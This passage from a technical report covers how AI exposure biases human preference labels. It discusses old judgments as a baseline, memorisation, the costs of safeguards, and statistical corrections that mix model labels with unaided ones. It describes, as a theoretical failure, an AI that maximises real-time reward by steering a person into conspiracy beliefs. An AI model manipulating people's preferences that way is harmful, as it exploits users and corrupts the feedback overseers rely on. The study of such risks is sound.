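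The collector can also repeat some pairs in which neither answer sounds like an assistant. If A falls by 7 points on the assistant-like pairs and the favourite falls by 2 on the neutral ones, the extra 5 points are more likely to come from AI. But subtracting one drop from the other raises the standard error to about 3.1 points, so a 5-point gap could easily be chance. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power needs a standard error of about 1.8 points. Hiring more raters can't bring it that low, because the two sets of 1,000 old labels alone contribute 2.2 points. A collector should therefore check how many old labels exist before paying for new ones.

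The repeat must copy the old task in every other respect, including the instructions, the screen, the pay and the training. This is often hard because published data sets rarely include everything the original raters saw.

### When the model has already seen the data

Developers train models on most of the public web, which includes the archives, survey results and comparisons described above. The model is therefore not independent of the old judgments, even though it had no influence on them, and no cut-off date can fix this. Burden and colleagues note that AI developers usually use "contamination" to mean this leakage of test data into training data, not AI text on the web.

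A reward model may score well because it memorized the answers, if its training data included the test pairs or other data sets built from them. A language model can also reproduce a survey's published percentages while taking quite different positions in ordinary conversation. Developers should therefore test its positions with realistic requests rather than by quoting the survey's questions.

To estimate how much memorisation helps, the collector needs unpublished comparisons from the same period, such as those from a company's old projects. Suppose a reward model is right on 76% of 1,000 public pairs and 68% of 1,000 unpublished ones. The 8-point gap has a standard error of 2 points. If the two sets are equally difficult, memorisation probably accounts for most of the gap, and 68% is the better estimate of the model's accuracy without memorisation. Rewording the public answers is an easier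 check, but the old raters' judgments may not apply to the new wording.

Unpublished old judgments are more useful than public ones, and companies should keep theirs out of training. A company that ran surveys or product tests before 2022 may have some without realising it. The owner should give the judgments a date that others can verify, store them where they can't be used for training, and test models on them sparingly. Repeatedly choosing models by their scores on the same judgments favours those that happen to do well on that set, even if no model trains on it.

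Old data also cover only what people were asked at the time. No one in 2021 judged how an AI agent should handle a customer's bank account, or which of two answers better explains an event in 2025. Each dataset also draws on a narrow group of people. The Reddit data reflect people who vote in 18 mostly English-language forums, Anthropic recruited its crowdworkers in the United States, and public-domain books mostly record the opinions of authors who died long ago. These data can show that current raters differ from some earlier group, but not that they differ from people in general.

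### Whether earlier preferences are the right target

Even if a developer had perfect records of what people preferred in 2021, it would not be obvious that a model should satisfy those preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues (2024) study this problem using a formal model in which a person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the AI does.

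In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and gives the first exposure a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each further exposure +100. An AI that maximises the rewards Bob gives at the time will therefore convert him if it can plan at least three steps ahead. An AI that maximises his original preferences will leave him alone, so old data seems to be the better choice in this case. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the same rule keeps him one, and would push him back if he ever changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They add that retraining the reward model from time to time may not help, because someone who is locked in may ask to stay that way.

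Acting on a person's earlier preferences can also lead to a life they come to hate. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so an AI encourages him to become one. He then finds that he dislikes the life, but if only his original preferences count, the AI keeps encouraging him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts, and find a serious fault in each.

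| Rule | Which preferences count | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Gives even more licence to influence, because earlier views count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Lock-in, and possible misery later |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at each moment without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still influence them badly |
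| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their natural development unchanged | May permit little more than doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still allows clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Designers must decide what is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the AI | May permit nothing at all |

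Ordinary RLHF can be compared to optimizing final reward, which reflects people's standards after the AI has influenced them, because raters judge answers after reading them and may already have been persuaded by them. Training on judgments from 2021 is closest to optimizing initial reward, which reflects people's standards before that influence. It removes the incentive to flatter today's raters, but it also fixes the standard at one date, including opinions that people have since had good reasons to abandon.

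Carroll and colleagues measure an AI's influence against natural shifts, meaning how a person's preferences would have changed without the AI. The definition of independence used for labels is closest to this baseline, because it depends on what the same rater would have chosen had the model been different. Old judgments only approximate that choice, and less well each year, because people would have changed since 2021 even if nobody had built a chatbot. Repeating a task measures influence against the person's starting preferences, so it can't separate influence from ordinary change.

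The examples are deliberately small, and they assume that the designers know exactly how preferences will change. Carroll and colleagues use them to prove that each rule can fail, not to measure how often it does. They also point out that some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are meant to influence people, so a model that never changed anyone's mind would not be ideal either.

How much a judgment's age matters depends on its subject. A 2021 judgment of whether a summary left out the main point of a Reddit post is probably as good as one made today, but a 2021 opinion on working from home, or on what counts as an offensive word, may be out of date.

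When a repeated task shows a change, current raters with little AI exposure can help developers decide how to respond, because they are the closest comparison for how people's judgments would have changed without AI. Suppose 62% of raters chose answer A in 2021, and now 61% of low-exposure raters and 55% of regular AI users choose it. If the gap remains after adjusting for age, the developer has some reason to suspect AI influence and to give the low-exposure group's labels more weight on similar items. If both groups are at 55%, the change probably also reached people who rarely use AI, and training the model to match the 2021 figure would mean overriding their current judgments.

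## What the safeguards cost and how to divide a budget

Old judgments cost little to use, but a developer has to pay people for every new one, and most safeguards make each one more expensive. A model can label the same item for a small fraction of the price. The developer has to decide how many unaided human labels to buy and whether model labels can usefully supplement them.

### Current prices

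In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs about $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes over $10 per prompt. He estimates that an AI label costs less than $0.01.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop* (2026) reports that people recruited through Prolific labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech at a cost of $416, or $0.083 each. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. The human labels were cheap because the comments were short. The pay breakdown implies about 26 hours of work, or 19 seconds per comment. A rater may need several minutes to compare two long answers.

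Prolific recommends paying at least £9 or $12 an hour and requires at least £6 or $8. It usually adds a fee of 42.8% for companies and 33.3% for universities and non-profits, according to its 2025 price page. At the £12 an hour and 20 comparisons an hour assumed earlier, a company would pay about £0.86 per label, or $1.14 at the exchange rate in the hate-speech study. This estimate agrees with Lambert's.

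Expert answers have no standard price. At the $50 to $150 an hour that METR paid programmers, an answer that takes half an hour would cost $25 to $75 before fees. Experts in other professions may charge more.

Cheaper labels are not always worse. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024), 415 crowd workers sorted 3,177 segments of research abstracts into five classes, with 20 workers judging each segment on each of two screen designs. The best method of combining the workers' labels was 81.5% accurate, and GPT-4 alone was 83.6% accurate. Adding GPT-4's labels to the workers' raised accuracy to 87.5% with the best of eight combining methods. GPT-4 was better at every class except findings, where the workers were better. The workers had not seen GPT-4's answers, so combining the two sets of labels could correct errors in each.

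### What each safeguard costs

The dollar figures below are estimates that include Prolific's fee for companies, and most convert the worked examples from earlier sections.

| Safeguard | Route it closes | Routes it leaves open | Money and time | Effect on label quality | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide suggestions and lock the first answer | Suggestions on screen | All the others | No fee; experts may work at half the speed | More slips and overlooked options | Strong: controlled experiments |
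| Record criteria before showing outputs | Outputs changing the rater's standards | Earlier AI exposure, chatbot use | $3.80 and ten minutes per prompt | Misses faults that people notice only in outputs | Weak: small qualitative studies |
| Hire raters with little AI exposure | Earlier habits and tastes | Chatbot use, instructions, the answers compared | $137 of screening per rater if one in 20 qualifies | An older panel that may not want what users want | Indirect |
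| Ask raters not to use AI and add technical hurdles | Part of chatbot use | Raters who ignore or work around them | Almost nothing | Possibly more careless answers | Moderate for writing, none for comparisons |
| Supervise sessions | Chatbot use during the task | Earlier habits, instructions, the answers compared | A fifth more per label by video, two-thirds more in a room | A less varied panel | No measured effect |
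| Hide model names, randomise sides, match formatting | Cues about which model wrote an answer | Tone and content | Some programming | Slight loss of useful formatting | Mixed, mostly from other tasks |
| Include human answers in some pairs | Part of the limit on what raters can choose | Suggestions, chatbot use, instructions | $0.76 per pair if each answer serves five pairs | Many human answers are worse than the model's | Untested as a safeguard |
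| Have people write the instructions | Instructions | All the others | Staff time | Staff may overlook useful points | Indirect |
| Test against pre-2022 comparisons | Current raters' habits, for testing only | Models may have trained on the data | Staff time | Old topics and narrow groups of people | Good on age, untested for detecting influence |

The control arm has no row because it measures influence but doesn't block any route for it. Hiding suggestions and writing instructions without a model cost little, so every collection can do both. Low-exposure panels and supervised sessions cost much more and have weaker evidence, so it makes sense to use them first for the test labels.

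### Correcting influenced labels with a small unaided set

A developer that already has many model-influenced labels can use a small set of unaided labels to correct them. The influenced labels can come from raters who saw suggestions or directly from a model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023.

Suppose the developer wants to know how often its model beats a rival. It has influenced labels on N items. On n other items, chosen at random, it has both an influenced label (f) and an unaided one (Y). The estimate is

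estimate = mean of f over the N items + mean of (Y − f) over the n paired items

If the model wins 64% of the influenced comparisons, and unaided labels on the paired items favour it 9 percentage points less often than influenced ones do, the estimate is 55%. Errors of any kind in the influenced labels don't bias this estimate, because the 9-point correction subtracts, on average, the same error that those labels add to the 64%.

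For labels that come directly from a model, the control arm already supplies the pairs, because the software stores the hidden suggestion with each unaided label. For assisted labels, a second rater has to judge the same item with the suggestion on screen. The first rater's revised answer can't replace the second rater's, because people who answer before seeing a suggestion may respond to it differently from people who see it at the start.

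The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

variance = s_f²/N + s_d²/n

Here s_f is the standard deviation of the influenced labels and s_d that of the differences Y − f. If an influenced label costs c_f and an unaided one c_u, each paired item costs c_u + c_f. The best variance that a budget B can buy is

(s_f√c_f + s_d√(c_u + c_f))² / B

The developer reaches the minimum variance by dividing the money between the two sets in the proportion s_f√c_f to s_d√(c_u + c_f). Spending everything on unaided labels gives a variance of s_Y²c_u/B, where s_Y is the labels' standard deviation. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) derives a formula of the same form for estimates about one kind of input. It recommends spending a small part of the budget on a pilot to estimate the two standard deviations, then dividing the rest.

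### When the mix is worth buying

Both invented cases below use yes-or-no labels that split about evenly, so s_f and s_Y are 0.5. An influenced label costs one unit.

| | Frequent disagreement | Rare disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which the two labels differ | 20% | 5% |
| Net bias of influenced labels | 10 points | None |
| s_d² | 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Cost of an unaided label | 5 | 20 |
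| Variance of the mix | 2.46/B | 2.32/B |
| Variance of unaided labels alone | 1.25/B | 5/B |

When disagreement is frequent, unaided labels alone give a more precise estimate than a mix of influenced labels and pairs. On a budget of 10,000 units, their standard error is 1.1 points, against 1.6 for the mix. When disagreement is rare, the mix is more precise, at 1.5 points against 2.2, and unaided labels would need more than twice the budget to match it. The best division in that case is about 3,280 influenced labels and 320 pairs.

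These formulas slightly understate the value of the mix because they leave the paired items out of the first mean. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses every item in both places where possible. Its error formula gives about 1.5/B for frequent disagreement and 2.1/B for rare disagreement, so the best option in each case stays the same. The paper also derives the best share of items to send to the more expensive rater, 11% in the rare-disagreement case. Its rule assumes that the developer buys the cheap label for every item, so it can recommend a mix even where unaided labels alone would be better, and the developer has to check that option separately.

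The mix wins only if s_f√c_f + s_d√(c_u + c_f) is smaller than s_Y√c_u. With evenly split labels and no net bias, this sets a limit on how often the two labels can differ:

| An unaided label costs | The mix wins if the labels differ on fewer than |
|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.4% of items |
| 5 times as much | 6.4% |
| 20 times as much | 14% |
| 100 times as much | 20% |

Showing suggestions to paid raters rarely makes their labels cheap enough. Schroeder and colleagues' raters were slower with suggestions. Choi and colleagues' experts were about 2.3 times faster, but even that speed-up would put the limit at only about 2%. Few projects could meet that limit, because two people often disagree about close comparisons even when neither sees a suggestion. A developer should either buy unaided labels or get labels directly from a model, which can cost a hundredth as much.

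Even at that price gap, a model that disagrees with raters on one item in five only breaks even under the simple formula. The developer can do better by giving the model's labels less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) multiplies the model's labels by a number λ in both means, which keeps the estimate unbiased for any fixed λ. With a well-chosen λ, the variance is no higher than that of the same unaided labels alone. Here the best λ is 0.6, and if the paired items also count in both means, combining model labels with unaided labels costs about 26% less than using only unaided labels for the same precision.

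Savings may be smaller in practice. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) argues that a language model used as a judge "won't beat twice the data". In its tests, the savings were even smaller than this theoretical limit allows. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that corrected model labels beat human labels alone only in some ranges of judge accuracy and true score.

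Developers can save more by choosing which items people judge. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) uses a model to pick the most informative items and reports saving over 80% of the sample budget in its experiments. Angelopoulos and colleagues send items to the expensive rater more often when the cheap one is likely to be wrong, and weight each item to offset its chance of selection. Their method needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate GPT-4's win rate over Claude 2.1 to within about 5 points, but the expensive rater in that test was another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

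This approach also depends on the model being uncertain where it is wrong. If it is confidently wrong about a topic, people will rarely judge items on that topic, and the few they do judge will have very large weights. A minimum chance of selection, perhaps one in ten, limits both problems.

Like the control arm, these methods miss any taste for AI writing that the unaided raters already had.

### From an average to a reward model

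An average needs only one correction, but a reward model learns many patterns, and suggestions may push labels in different directions on different kinds of item. In the rare-disagreement case, the overall correction estimated from 320 pairs has a standard error of 1.3 points. If those pairs are split equally among ten kinds of prompt, the correction for each kind has a standard error of about 4 points.

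The same idea can still work if the developer corrects the training loss, the number that training tries to make small. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) do this for direct preference optimization in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. They calculate the loss on all the AI labels, then add the loss on human labels minus the loss on AI labels for the paired items. On average, this equals the loss they would get if humans had labelled every item, whatever the current state of the model. If the human-labelled answers came from a different model, they reweight those answers to match the ones in training.

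Their theory suggests that the budget arithmetic partly carries over. The part of the error that comes from the human labels grows with the square root of the disagreement rate and shrinks with the square root of the number of human labels. Cutting disagreement from 20% to 5% would therefore reduce the number of human labels needed for the same error from this source to about a quarter. This is a bound under idealised conditions, so it is useful for planning a pilot but not for setting a budget.

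Xia and colleagues tested the method with 20% correct labels and 80% cheap ones. In two tests, they made the cheap labels by randomly flipping 40% of the human labels in public data sets. In another, a small language model provided the cheap labels and a larger one provided the correct labels in place of people. The table shows how often another AI model preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers.

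| Test | Uncorrected mix | Corrected mix | Correct labels on every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random errors | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random errors | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, a small model's own errors | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered about 90% of the lost performance when errors were random, but only 60% when they came from a real model, which is closer to what a developer would face. The tests also did not include a model trained only on the 20% of correct labels, so it is unclear whether the cheap labels were worth adding.

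*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison for image generators. With human labels on a quarter of the pairs and AI labels on the rest, the corrected method scored about as well as using human labels on every pair. It also beat using the human-labeled quarter alone in all four tests on the main measure, an automatic preference score, but sometimes only slightly. In one test, the quarter alone and the full set of human labels both scored 21.61, so the test could hardly show that the method saves human labels.

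Pham and colleagues also show what the correction does to a single label. If 1 means the first image is better and 0 means the second is, training on the corrected loss is the same as training on this label for each paired item:

corrected label = AI label + (all items / human-labelled items) × (human label − AI label)

If people label a quarter of the items, the multiplier is 4. When the AI chose the first image and the person chose the second, the corrected label is 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3. This pushes training strongly toward the person's choice, even if that choice was a careless click. Quality checks on the unaided labels therefore matter more, even though there are fewer labels to check.

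The model that supplies the cheap labels should not have been trained on the paired items. If it was, it will agree with the unaided labels on those items, and the correction will shrink toward zero even though the model is still wrong on other items. A developer that uses its reward model as the cheap labeller should therefore keep some unaided labels out of that model's training data and use them for the correction.

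*RLTHF* (2025) instead used a reward model to help direct human labels to 6–7% of items and then to relabel the whole data set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the resulting language model better than one trained entirely on human labels. Xia and colleagues and Pham and colleagues also relied on automatic judges. An AI judge may have similar preferences to the AI that gave the labels, so these results can't show that people would prefer the trained models.

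Developers can test the AI labels themselves by training one reward model on the unaided labels alone and another on the corrected mix, then comparing both on unaided labels that neither has seen. If the model trained on the mix doesn't do better, the AI labels aren't helping.

### A plan for a small team

The first plan is for a team with $10,000 that is adapting an existing model. Raters see no suggestions, and the team buys no AI labels for training. A correction would help little, because estimating it well would use up much of the unaided set.

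| Purchase | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and trial task to find raters | 100 usable raters | $1,390 |
| Comparisons for training | 4,500 | $5,130 |
| Comparisons on supervised video calls, for testing | 1,000 | $1,350 |
| Human answers, each used in five training pairs | 90 | $340 |
| Criteria lists for test prompts | 100 | $380 |
| Expert reference answers | 10 | $500 |
| Replacement labels and other costs | | $910 |

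The recruitment figure uses the earlier arithmetic and assumes no limit on raters' AI use. The survey still records each person's AI use and attitudes to AI, and the team turns away anyone who has labelled with the help of AI suggestions. Raters who pass the trial do about 55 comparisons each. Twenty of these raters work only on supervised calls, and the team never trains on their labels. Staff write the instructions without using a model.

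For less than $55 at Lambert's price, the team can run a popular chatbot on all 5,500 pairs and make the comparison described earlier between home and supervised raters. With so few supervised raters, this comparison would reliably detect copying only if about a fifth of home labels came from the chatbot. If the assistant won't answer specialist questions, the money for expert answers is better spent on more test labels.

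### A plan for a large developer

The second plan is for a developer with $1 million to spend on one round of training. It assumes $0.01 per AI label and $2 per human comparison, since long-term raters cost more than people on a crowd platform.

| Purchase | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot across ten kinds of prompt | 5,000 unaided comparisons | $10,000 |
| Prompts where the AI judge rarely disagrees with raters | 500,000 AI labels, with unaided labels on a random 100,000 | $205,000 |
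| All other prompts | 200,000 unaided comparisons | $400,000 |
| Human answers, each used in five pairs | 6,000 | $40,000 |
| Test labels from low-exposure raters on supervised calls | 20,000 | $100,000 |
| Criteria lists for test prompts | 2,000 | $13,000 |
| Expert reference answers | 2,000 | $100,000 |
| Experiment on a month of AI use | 300 people | $70,000 |
| Replacement labels and other costs | | $62,000 |

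The pilot shows how often the AI judge disagrees with raters on each kind of prompt. At these prices, the simple mix halves the cost of estimating an average if they disagree on 10% of items, but saves only about 6% if they disagree on 20%. It is reasonable to use the mix for kinds of prompt with disagreement below 10% and unaided labels for the rest. The mix will probably suit prompts with checkable answers or explicit instructions, where independence matters least. Contested questions, which need raters in the authority role, should go to people no matter how often the judge agrees with them.

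The judge should come from a different model family than the model being trained. Using several judges will add little if they make the same mistakes. If the developer wants several, *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes how to divide a fixed budget among them while keeping the estimate unbiased.

The test labels come from 400 people who judge 50 pairs each. Hiring 200 people to judge 200 pairs each would cost more, about $117,000, because the extra labels cost more than the developer saves on screening. With the correlation used earlier, those 40,000 labels would give as much information as about 3,650 independent ones, compared with about 5,800 for the 20,000 labels in the plan.

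The experiment on AI use is the month-long one proposed earlier. It splits 300 low-exposure people into two halves and pays one half to use an assistant for ten minutes a day. If the two halves make similar choices, the developer has a reason to relax the limit on AI use in the next round, which would save most of the $55,000 cost of screening the test panel.
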